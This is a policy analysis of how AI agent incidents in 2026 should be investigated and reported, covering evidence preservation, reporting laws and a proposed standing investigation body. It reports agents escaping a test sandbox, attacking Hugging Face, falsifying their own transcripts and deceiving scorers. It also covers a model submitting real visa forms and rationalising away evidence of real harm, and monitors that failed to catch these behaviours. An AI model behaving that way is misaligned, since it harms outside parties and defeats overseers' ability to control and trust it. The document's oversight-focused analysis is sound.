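The best protection is to keep logs where the agents can't reach them. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had administrator rights on the system that held it. METR could not rule out that the agents had altered the board. In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical. Investigators should also compare transcripts with network logs and the victim's records, since an agent would have to falsify all of them consistently to escape notice.

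### When an AI model reads the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, tokens being the word fragments that models read and write. The outside researchers had AI agents do most of the reading, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as some of the attackers.

Its work was often poor. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an attacker had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive. The researchers had a second agent review the case, and it suggested that the first had perhaps been too harsh. METR did not catch the model lying but was not confident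 that it would have noticed a lie.

Anthropic had a similar problem with its monitoring. The company tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught its incidents. The monitors missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's repeated claims that everything was simulated misled them too.

Investigators need AI because people could not read this much material in a useful time. METR still considered AI's help essential. Investigators could use a model from a different developer, and plant known cases of misconduct to see how many it finds. People should also reread a random sample of the passages it marks as harmless. If they check 200 and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate among the rest is below about 1.5%.

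### Is written reasoning reliable testimony?

The attackers at OpenAI wrote openly in their reasoning about cheating and falsifying their records, and showed no sign of trying to falsify the reasoning itself. METR isn't sure why, but notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which penalising a model for writing about cheating could lead it to hide bad behaviour. An investigator should therefore check the records of what a model was rewarded for in training before relying on what it wrote.

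Mythos 5's reasoning was much less reliable. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each result it had received during the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged such signs in about 1% of its actions.

Its answers to questions were unreliable too. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read, and 13% of the time otherwise. In some replays, it admitted a small chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing. It then withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

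Leading questions can distort a model's answers, as they can with human witnesses. In 75% of its answers, Opus 4.7 said it had permission to attack the real company. When the researchers asked who had given permission, it always conceded that nobody had. It may have honestly reconsidered, or it may have given the answer it thought the questioner wanted.

Anthropic also used tools that translate the models' internal activity into words. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, one tool's output suggested that the model represented them as real. But these tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive.

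An investigator can question a model in ways that would be impossible with a pilot. The investigator can take copies of the model as it was at any point before the harm occurred and ask them the same question hundreds of times, in different wordings. This makes contradictions easy to find but doesn't show which answer is true, so the model's written reasoning is most useful for suggesting causes that the investigator can then test by replay.

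### Mistake, recklessness or intent

Model forensics is the method of working out why a model misbehaved. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* distinguishes a mistake, in which a model causes harm without realising it, from misalignment, in which it knowingly violates the user's intent. The distinction affects the remedy. If a confused agent deletes a monitoring program, a filter that asks for permission before deletions may be enough, but an agent that wanted to escape monitoring would look for a way around it.

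The essay lists ten alarming cases that turned out to have more benign explanations. In one, models disabled a shutdown mechanism and kept working on mathematics problems. They appeared to be protecting themselves, but the behaviour disappeared once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the problems.

Investigators test a suspected motive by working out what else it should lead the model to do. In one study, the model Kimi K2 Thinking was supposed to fix errors in some code before submitting it, but in 13% of runs it bypassed the check. If it was avoiding work, it should do this less often when there were fewer errors, and it did. If it was also trying to deceive the user, it should choose a narrow review, which would miss the shortcut, more often after taking the shortcut than after fixing the errors, but it did not. The researchers concluded that the model was lazy,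 but found no substantial evidence of misalignment. They said the model might have recognised the test or failed to understand it.

The essay counts as a motive any simple factor that helps to explain a model's behaviour across many situations. Some critics object that models may not have motives in the human sense, and that one part of a model might drive an action while another represents it as wrong. The essay's definition is still good enough for prevention, because an investigator can check whether the factor predicts what the model will do next.

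Mythos 5's behavior doesn't fit well as either accident or intent. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest, but the model had ample evidence that it might be harming real people and explained that evidence away. The company calls this biased reasoning and recklessness. Criminal law treats recklessness as a category between accident and intent, and AI investigators probably need a similar one.

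They should also be careful with the word "benign". In one of the essay's ten cases, an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, took overly aggressive actions because it was too eager to finish its tasks. Anthropic now regards some of that model's actions as a milder form of the recklessness that Mythos 5 showed on the real internet.

### What to preserve, and for how long

Ezell and colleagues distinguish between what a company should put in an incident report and what it should keep in case investigators ask for it. The company can keep much more than it reports, because it doesn't have to publish what it keeps. The gaps in the 2026 evidence suggest what a preservation rule should cover.

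| Evidence | Routine retention | After a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts, including reasoning, with the time of each action | 12 months | Keep everything from the affected agents and any they communicated with |
| Tool, network and security logs | 12 months, out of the agents' reach | Keep, and ask outside companies to keep theirs |
| Instructions, permissions and software versions | 12 months | Keep a working copy of the whole set-up |
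| Files and servers the agents used | None | Copy before any repair or reset |
| Model weights | As long as the model's transcripts | Keep the model in a form that investigators can run securely |
| Training data and reward records | As long as the weights | Keep, with intermediate versions of the model |
| Alerts, approvals and staff messages about the agents | 12 months | Keep, including messages from before the incident |

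The rule should take effect at the first credible sign that an agent has got around a limit set by its operator, even if nobody has been hurt and the cause is unknown. At OpenAI, the security alert of 26–27 June would have triggered it more than a week before the company erased the messages. A rule that applied only to confirmed harm would have taken effect after the attack.

Routinely keeping records for twelve months allows for incidents that nobody notices at first. Anthropic did not find its January 2026 incident until August, and under a six-month limit it might have deleted the evidence by then. After a trigger, the company should keep all its records until the investigators release them, as airlines must. If nobody opens an investigation, two years would be a reasonable minimum, since the NTSB can take that long to investigate a major accident.

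Storing the weights would cost little. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A better objection is that thieves could steal a dangerous model that the company would otherwise have deleted. The company can reduce that risk by encrypting the weights and letting investigators run the model only on its premises.

Privacy is a more serious problem when agents work for customers, because their transcripts may contain medical records or business secrets. Sidhu and colleagues warn that people might be identified even from anonymised logs. The full rule should therefore apply first to a company's tests and its own internal agents, where all the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents described here began. For customers' agents, it would be safer to keep transcripts for a shorter period by default and hold them longer only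 if they are connected to a trigger.

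## Which AI incidents must be reported, and who may investigate them

An outside investigator can only examine an incident that somebody has disclosed. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents spent four days attacking Hugging Face, and California officials said the incident fell below the threshold in the state's AI safety law, so OpenAI did not have to report it. The company did notify the EU, although it is unclear whether EU law required it to. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, describes both responses and adds that the EU does not require an independent investigation of the incidents its rules cover. California and New York do not require one either.

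### What companies must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to companies that train frontier models, meaning models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. They must report a "critical safety incident", which is any of the following:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
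- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The company loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

A risk is catastrophic if an AI model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same definition.

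The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" by the harm it causes. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of harm: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 of the Act applies this definition to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55 applies it to the most capable general-purpose models, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

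| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU, high-risk systems | EU, most capable general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One of the four incidents above | Same as California | One of the four harms above | Same four harms |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from having reason to believe it happened | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | "Without undue delay" |
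| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | National authorities | The European Commission's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| Near misses | Only some cases of deception | Same as California | No | No |
| Internal testing | Yes, with the exception for deception tests | Same as California | Mostly exempt before the system is on the market | Disputed |
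| Independent investigation | Not required | Not required | Not required, but the provider must investigate | Not required, but the AI Office may investigate |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, makes the vague European deadline more precise, for example by allowing five days for a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach.

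Article 73 also has the closest thing in these laws to a rule on preserving evidence. Until it has told the authorities, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. OpenAI erased evidence when it replaced its compromised software repository, but the rule would not have prevented this because it covers only high-risk systems.

The public will learn little from the American reports. According to the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, California's reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state will produce only an annual summary with anonymised totals. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York has a similar exemption and will start its summaries a year later.

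Some secrecy is reasonable, since a report may describe a weakness that the company has not yet fixed. But keeping a report from the public does not prevent its use as evidence against the company. New York's office must consider passing reports to the attorney general, who can sue the company for breaking the same law. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the institute LawAI, finds it unclear what will follow from a report in California, and notes that the law does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation if they report a danger themselves.

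### Why the attack fell below California's threshold

Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, and no known damage came close to $1 billion, so it was not one of the first three kinds of incident.

The fourth is harder to judge. The agents tried to fool an automated scorer, and some of them falsified their own transcripts. The exception for tests probably would not apply, because OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception of its own staff. The duty to report therefore depends on whether the deception showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could argue that the falsified entries were small and easy to spot. A critic could answer that hundreds of agents had joined an attack partly to learn how to deceive their overseers. The company makes this judgement first, and it has an obvious reason to decide that no report is required.

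California's legislators amended their bill so that some kinds of incident must be reported only if they actually cause harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. An earlier draft of the bill might have covered the attack.

AI companies deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, so a law that required a report for every broken rule would overwhelm a small state office. But California's reporting trigger is so narrow that it mostly excludes near misses, the incidents that offer lessons with the least harm. GovAI recommends covering near misses and making clear that incidents in training, testing and internal use count. To limit the workload, a state could require full reports only when an agent gets outside its permitted environment, and accept brief summaries of other incidents.

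New York's law would probably have led to the same answer as California's about the attack. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the text of the RAISE Act, differs in two useful ways. Its 72-hour reporting period can start before the company has formally decided that an incident occurred, so managers can't gain time by delaying that decision. The new office can also write rules that require more information after an incident. It could perhaps use this power to ask for the results of an investigation, but could not easily use it to change the definition of an incident. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March.

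#### When the clock starts

These deadlines help little if a company doesn't notice the incident. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company detected this in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. The company also took seven months to find its January incident.

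It can also be hard to say when a company knew. OpenAI's on-call staff knew more in late June than the leaders responsible for incident response did, and neither state's law specifies whose knowledge counts. Sidhu and colleagues list a related unsolved problem, how to decide when a single AI incident begins and ends. If the break-ins of May, June and July were one incident, a deadline might have started running before the agents reached Hugging Face.

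### Does the European definition fit?

The attack on Hugging Face does not fit the EU's definition of a serious incident very well either. It killed nobody and did not disrupt critical infrastructure. The agents copied private code and ran commands on production servers, which might amount to serious harm to property. If they exposed personal data, they might also have caused a breach of fundamental rights. Both arguments are plausible but not obviously right, and OpenAI's decision to notify the authorities doesn't settle the matter, because a company may report an incident simply to be cautious.

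Lawyers have also questioned whether the AI Act covers testing at all. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released, so the company has a good argument for the exemption. The argument is weaker for the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, if OpenAI was already selling that model in the EU.

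The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as something a developer does on purpose to gather data, so an accidental escape may not count, even though the agents reached the real world. A court might read the Act this way, although it would be odd for a developer to have fewer duties because it failed to contain its agents.

The European Commission is pressing ahead anyway. Its AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, after the attack. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, but the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described requests covering security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people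 use the models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the case as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson publicly confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission also wants to know whether the agents hit any EU-based organisations.

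The Commission may not need to prove that a serious incident took place. People familiar with its plans told Bloomberg that the attacks could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. That approach would avoid the argument about harm, but the Commission would still have to overcome the exemption for research.

Of the authorities described here, the AI Office has the strongest powers designed for investigating AI developers. The Act lets it demand documents, test a model and appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, so engineers who talk to it have much the same reason to be careful as pilots who talk to the FAA. Its investigation may establish more facts than METR's did, because OpenAI can't limit it to seven questions. But the office has to decide whether a company broke the law, and much of what caused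 the attack may have been legal.

### What Washington has asked for

The US government started asking for incident reports in October 2026, after the disclosure that an Anthropic model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Hoefer reports that the department processed none of the applications and that Anthropic itself told the government about the episode.

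The White House's new task force on AI, called the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and quickly remedy any harm. Its leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October. A company that ignored the demand would risk the government's displeasure, which matters to any large AI company, but it is hard to see what legal penalty it would face.

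The task force adopted its charter at the same meeting, Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. This started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, is to design a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and other problems.

#### Control incidents and near misses

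The next day, three federal agencies published a more useful document: NIST, the government's standards institute; the NSA, an intelligence agency that also works on cybersecurity; and CISA, which managed the Cyber Safety Review Board. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.

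The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator set. Those measures may be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to define the task or ensure human oversight. The event counts whether it happens in development, testing or use, even if it affects no one outside the company.

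A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

These definitions fit the events of 2026 much better than the state and European laws do. The attack on Hugging Face and the visa episode were clearly control incidents. The agents' first escape to the internet on 26 May and their takeover of the repository a month later probably were too. If OpenAI had recognised and reported the May escape under these definitions, the government would have known about the problem six weeks before the attack.

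The practices also address several mistakes described earlier. Companies should tell agents clearly which systems the task covers, as Anthropic had not done. They should keep tamper-resistant logs, preserve evidence and look for root causes. After an incident, they should also strengthen containment before restarting agents. OpenAI resumed testing in July, and its agents got out again within days.

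The definition counts an action as instructed even if the instruction came from an attacker, for instance through hidden text on a web page. The agencies had a sensible reason for this, since a hijacked agent needs a different remedy from one that ignored its limits by itself. But the company may not know which happened until somebody investigates, so a reporting rule based on this definition should require a report whenever an agent crosses a limit and leave the cause to be determined later. The word "significant" also needs a clearer definition, and the agencies have left a scale of severity for future work.

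Because the practices are voluntary, a company can follow the easy ones and skip the rest. Two things could give them more force. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updating the institute's general guidelines on cybersecurity incidents as future work, and many organisations already use those guidelines. SB 53 also lets California accept compliance with a federal guidance document in place of its own reporting rule, if the document is at least as strict. If California approved such a document, a company that chose this option and then ignored the guidance would be breaking state law.

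None of this protects a company that reports candidly. Hoefer notes that a good report explains what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it, which a plaintiff or prosecutor would also want to know. If officials threaten companies over late reports, the reports should arrive promptly, but the companies' lawyers will probably have removed the most useful paragraphs.

### Auditors and pending bills

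Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The agreement implements an accord that AI executives signed with President Trump in September. The accord isn't legally binding, though Stan notes that Trump has called it "morally binding".

An auditor could be an improvement on METR's visit to OpenAI. The auditor would already know the company's systems when something went wrong, and might have seen the earlier warnings. It could also check whether the company had made the changes it promised.

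But the companies will choose and presumably pay their auditors, and voluntary commitments give an auditor no power to compel evidence, so it can examine only what its contract and its client allow. It can't order another company to hand over logs, as an investigator of the Hugging Face attack might need to, or promise a worried engineer that a prosecutor will never see their interview. Unless the contract provides otherwise, it can't publish its findings over the client's objection. The government's minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the companies are supposed to have hired the auditors who would presumably check those controls.

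At present, the American official most likely to use legal powers to investigate an AI incident is a state attorney general. Alabama's attorney general has already subpoenaed OpenAI. The two bills described earlier would each create a federal body to examine AI incidents, and Senator Markey's would give that body subpoena power. Either bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

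## A design for a standing AI investigation body

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law and AI say that no American agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate an AI incident properly. In early September 2026 they called for a federal body modelled on the NTSB, as Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reports. It could compel documents and testimony, would employ people able to examine AI systems, and could bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, it would open an investigation only after a clear trigger and limit it to the incident. The law would shield some confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that companies did not face several investigations of the same event.

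GovAI has concentrated on the rules such a body would need. Its brief of September 2026 asks lawmakers to:

- require reports of near misses;
- cover incidents in training, testing and internal use;
- require independent investigations of the serious ones;
- make it easier to tell whose agent did something;
- specify what data developers must preserve;
- try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly;
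- make developers plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and spread the lessons across the industry.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a more powerful agency. Before releasing an advanced model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk, for example by helping somebody attack the power grid. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, and the company would have 24 hours to report it. The agency could then investigate and order every relevant company to change its safety procedures. The plan applies only to models already in public use, so it would not have covered the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. It also leaves open whether a government agency would have the technical skill to do the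 work.

METR's model needs no new law. Companies would log incidents systematically, and independent researchers would lead or review the investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, METR suggests that a narrow first inquiry could give the public the basic facts before a full one is finished. At an event described by LawAI (2026), Arnold said that voluntary reports had already proved insufficient. METR's experience at OpenAI mostly supports this, since the company decided what the researchers could ask.

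### Should investigators be able to order fixes?

Ortega differs from the accident-board model mainly in giving the body power to order fixes. The attraction of that power is speed. The NTSB spent fifty years asking for positive train control, and an agency able to issue orders might have got it sooner.

But an agency that can issue orders is a regulator, so engineers would be more guarded with its investigators. It might also have to decide whether one of its own orders had contributed to an incident. Ortega's comparison with aviation supports separating investigation from regulation, because the NTSB investigates while the FAA writes the rules.

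In an emergency, such as an attack on a hospital by AI agents, somebody has to be able to stop the agents. A bipartisan House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let regulators slow, restrict, suspend or shut down a model depending on the severity of the threat, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. If a regulator held that power, the investigators could alert the regulator and would not have to use the power themselves.

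### Eleven requirements

These proposals and the record of older boards suggest eleven requirements for an AI investigation body. Most of the evidence comes from single cases, so "strong" in this table means only that a case clearly shows what goes wrong without the requirement.

| Requirement | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A statute | One memo emptied the Cyber Safety Review Board, while Congress kept the Chemical Safety Board open | Strong |
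| Its own choice of cases | The Cyber Safety Review Board never reviewed SolarWinds, its intended first case | Moderate, since nobody has proved a political motive |
| A trigger that includes near misses and internal testing | OpenAI's agents reached the internet six weeks before they attacked Hugging Face | Strong |
| Compelled access to models, data and staff | METR got adequate transcripts only because OpenAI invited it back | Strong |
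| A duty to preserve evidence | OpenAI lost the agents' earlier messages when it replaced its repository | Strong |
| Protected testimony | Pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the FAA, so NASA took over the programme | Moderate, since nobody has measured the extra candour |
| Control over publication | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative | Strong |
| Technical staff with conflict rules | Boeing withheld a study from an investigation that relied on its experts | Moderate, since RAND still wanted to keep company experts |
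| An addressee who must reply by a deadline | British governments gave no clear answer to 15% of the inquiry recommendations that auditors examined | Moderate, since a reply can be a refusal |
| Public tracking | Ten years after ministers accepted 19 proposals for better inquiries, they had implemented none | Moderate, since the NTSB tracks its recommendations and many still stall |
| A later check of effect | Hospitals used root cause analysis for two decades with little evidence that it protected patients | Weak, since few bodies have tried such checks |

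#### Independence and choice of cases

The statute should set fixed terms for the members and list the grounds for removing them. That may not be enough, because President Trump has removed two NTSB members who had similar protection. As a further safeguard, Congress could also let career staff continue investigations and publish factual reports when the board lacks a quorum. Only the findings of cause and the recommendations would have to wait for a quorum.

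The law should require the body to investigate some incidents, such as any in which an agent breaks into an outsider's systems or somebody dies, and let it choose which others to investigate. Each investigation should be able to cover earlier events that may share a cause with the incident. Arnold and Llerena want to keep each investigation within the incident, which is a fair protection against open-ended searches for wrongdoing. But OpenAI applied much the same principle when it defined the incident as the events of 7–13 July, which left out the warnings of May and June.

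#### What companies would have to report

Other industries already report containment failures even when they hurt nobody. Ortega notes that American laboratories must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if a genetically engineered organism escapes containment. In 2024 a nuclear plant in Connecticut reported that its secondary containment had not worked for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown.

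The federal agencies' definitions of a control incident and a near miss would be a good starting point for AI. But they rely on the word "significant", which leaves a tired employee to judge whether an event matters. Ortega's idea of written claims would help if it also covered internal testing. Before its hacking test, OpenAI would have had to write down that the agents could not reach the internet or each other. Both claims were false by 26 May. Anyone who saw an agent using the message board would only have had to compare that with the written claims.

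Companies would be tempted to make as few claims as possible, so that fewer events counted as incidents. Ortega suggests the government could review the claims in advance. It would be simpler to put a few standard claims in the rules, for instance that agents have no unapproved internet access, have no unapproved contact with each other, and cannot alter their own logs.

A 24-hour deadline for the first notice is reasonable if that notice can be a few lines long, with a fuller account two weeks later. The 24 hours should start when anyone responsible for security or monitoring learns of the event, because at OpenAI the on-call staff knew more than the leaders did.

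#### Getting the evidence

Ortega would give the agency black-box access, to send a model inputs and read its outputs, and some white-box access, to examine the model's inner workings. Investigators of the July attack would also have needed training records, interviews with on-call staff, and a working copy of the research model that OpenAI had locked away. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer restricted a crash investigation in this way, according to Fortune (2026).

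The body would also need the power to compel evidence from companies that did nothing wrong. The Decoder reports that the agents compromised credentials on four platforms besides Hugging Face. Neither OpenAI nor METR could have ordered those platforms to hand over their logs.

Some members of Congress already support a duty to preserve evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies keep model weights and telemetry (the automatic record of what a system did) for investigators. Fortune asked why OpenAI had not preserved about 10% of its agents' logs, a question the company would have had to answer under a preservation rule.

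Prosecutors, regulators, litigants and employers should not be able to use a person's statements to the body's investigators against that person, unless the person lied. Logs, emails and transcripts should not be protected in this way, so regulators and victims could still obtain them through the usual legal channels. The body's finding of cause should be inadmissible in damages suits, as the NTSB's is.

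Digital evidence is easy to copy, so the developer's experts need not get the head start that aircraft manufacturers have. The body could give the relevant logs to the developer's experts and, at the same time, give a victim such as Hugging Face a copy with any secrets unrelated to its case removed.

GovAI's safe harbour would protect the company, alongside the protection for witnesses. A developer that reported on time and kept its evidence could avoid a fine for the incident, unless it had acted recklessly. GovAI proposes a pilot first, which is sensible because an overly generous safe harbour would let a careless company escape a fine just by reporting promptly.

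#### Publishing the findings

The body should make the final decision about what it publishes. It would notify developers before disclosing anything they had marked confidential, and they could object but could not remove the material themselves.

Some findings would still be dangerous to publish, such as a method for breaking out of a sandbox that other companies use. These could go into a secret annex for the affected developers, the relevant agencies and members of Congress with clearance. The public report should state how many findings and recommendations the annex contains and their general subjects. It should also set a date for reviewing the annex's secrecy, because a weakness no longer needs to be secret once every company has fixed it.

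#### Staff and conflicts of interest

The body would need its own engineers to decide which replays to run and to recognise a misleading answer. It would still need the developer's experts, who understand their systems better than any outsider. These experts could work under the body's direction, as company experts do for the NTSB, but they should not decide which transcripts the body sees or write its analysis.

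Investigators should own no shares in AI developers and should stay off cases involving a recent employer. It would also be sensible to bar them, perhaps for a year, from joining a company they have investigated, but a much longer ban would probably drive away the people the body most needs. For similar reasons, the main tool for reading transcripts should not be the model under investigation.

#### After the report

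Everyone who receives a recommendation, including companies, should have to reply publicly within 90 days, as British air safety rules require. The body would publish a grade for each reply. It could also check implementation better than the NTSB can, because it could test a company's next model in a simulation of the old incident.

This test could give misleading results if a developer trains its model on the published scenario, or if the model detects the simulation and behaves better than usual. The body should therefore keep some versions of each scenario secret.

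Passing a test would still not prove that the harm had become rarer. To measure that, the body would need each developer's counts of control incidents and agent runs, since a company that doubled its use of agents would otherwise look more dangerous even if its incident rate had not changed. The body could also pick at random which minor cases to investigate and later compare the results with those of the cases it did not investigate, although with so few developers the comparison might take years to show anything.

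### The July 2026 incident, day by day

Applying this design to the attack on Hugging Face shows which of its benefits are fairly certain. The last column assumes that OpenAI obeyed the rules.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the body could have done |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet, and around this time staff noticed an agent using the message board | Received a short report, required OpenAI to keep the evidence, and begun a short investigation |
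| 26–27 June | Staff traced a security alert to the agents and let the test continue | Received a second report and asked who had approved this |
| 4–7 July | OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over the repository, rebuilt it and resumed testing | Made sure that OpenAI copied the old repository first, and urged it to fix the containment before restarting |
| 10–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face, which locked them out | Received a report from Hugging Face of an attack by unknown agents, and compared it with OpenAI's reports |
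| 16–21 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI then found and disclosed its part | Sent investigators to OpenAI, and ordered the other platforms to keep their logs |
| 29 July–26 August | METR and OpenAI agreed terms, and the researchers made three visits | Interviewed the on-call staff and replayed the research model |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR published their reports | Published the basic facts, including the warnings before July |
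| Early 2027 | Not yet known | Published its findings and recommendations, with replies due 90 days later |

Better evidence is the most certain benefit of a standing body. The messages from before 6 July would have survived, and investigators could have tested METR's theory of the motive instead of inferring the motive from transcripts.

It is much less certain that the body could have prevented the attack. After the collision near Reagan National, the NTSB took 37 days to make urgent recommendations. An AI body working at that speed from 26 May would have made its recommendations on 2 July, eight days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If OpenAI had sent its first report on 27 June, the recommendations would have come on 3 August, 24 days after the break-in. OpenAI could also have rejected them, though continuing the test after a written federal warning would have been risky.

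Reporting therefore depends on the employees who noticed the message board in May. They might have thought it was just a curiosity, and no reporting law can entirely prevent that.

The body might also have identified the attacker sooner. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it suspected an AI agent but did not know whose, and it did not learn more until the following week, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. An office that already had two reports of escaped OpenAI agents would have known to contact OpenAI.

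### Caseload, staff and cost

Nobody knows how many incidents a reporting law would uncover. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which drew on information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. A legal duty to report would cover more companies and more near misses, so this estimate assumes 400 reports a year.

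It also assumes 40 short investigations, each the size of METR's work at OpenAI (three people for four weeks). The six full investigations would each take eight people about five months. Six would have been enough to cover the main cases of 2026: the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's break-ins, Meta's, the UK institute's test, the false police tip and the visa applications.

| Work | Number a year | Working days each | Full-time staff | Computing |
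|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading reports | 400 | 2 | 4 | $0.4 million |
| Short investigations | 40 | 60 | 12 | $4 million |
| Full investigations | 6 | 800 | 24 | $12 million |
| Following up recommendations | All open ones | Varies | 5 | $0.6 million |
| Board members, lawyers, security and administration | | | 20 | |
| Total | | | 65 | $17 million |

Each employee works 200 days a year. At $400,000 per person, including offices and overheads, the staff would cost $26 million and the whole body $43 million. The Chemical Safety Board spends at least $280,000 per employee on the same basis, but AI engineers are more expensive to employ.

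The computing figure is based on the $400,000 worth of credits that METR used at OpenAI. A full investigation would involve reading more of the evidence and checking it more carefully, so the estimate triples that to $1.2 million. Another $800,000 would pay for 10,000 replays at $80 each, enough to test 25 changes with 400 runs each. Short investigations would usually involve far fewer agents than the Hugging Face attack, so the budget for each is $100,000.

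These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Doubling the number of full investigations would add about $22 million, while handling ten times as many reports would add only $18 million, so the body could afford a broad reporting rule as long as it chose its full investigations carefully. It would cost $43 million, about three times as much as the Chemical Safety Board, and have about a sixth of the NTSB's staff.

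### Objections

Lessons from AI failures may expire quickly, because developers replace their models every few months. This is a good reason not to spend two years on a report, but a weaker reason not to investigate at all, since many of the causes in 2026 had little to do with a particular model. Agents had impossible tasks and no way to give up, staff misunderstood what a sandbox was connected to, and warnings did not reach the people in charge. The UK institute also found similar behaviour in models from several developers. Some findings will still be out of date when they appear, and the body should drop recommendations that no longer matter.

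Because there are so few AI developers, they can adopt a recommendation quickly, but it is also hard to conceal which company a report concerns. Confidential reporting would therefore protect AI engineers less well than it protects pilots.

#### Nobody to receive the recommendations

The United States has no equivalent of the FAA for AI, but the body could still send most of its recommendations directly to developers. Companies usually end up complying with the NTSB, though AI companies may be less cooperative.

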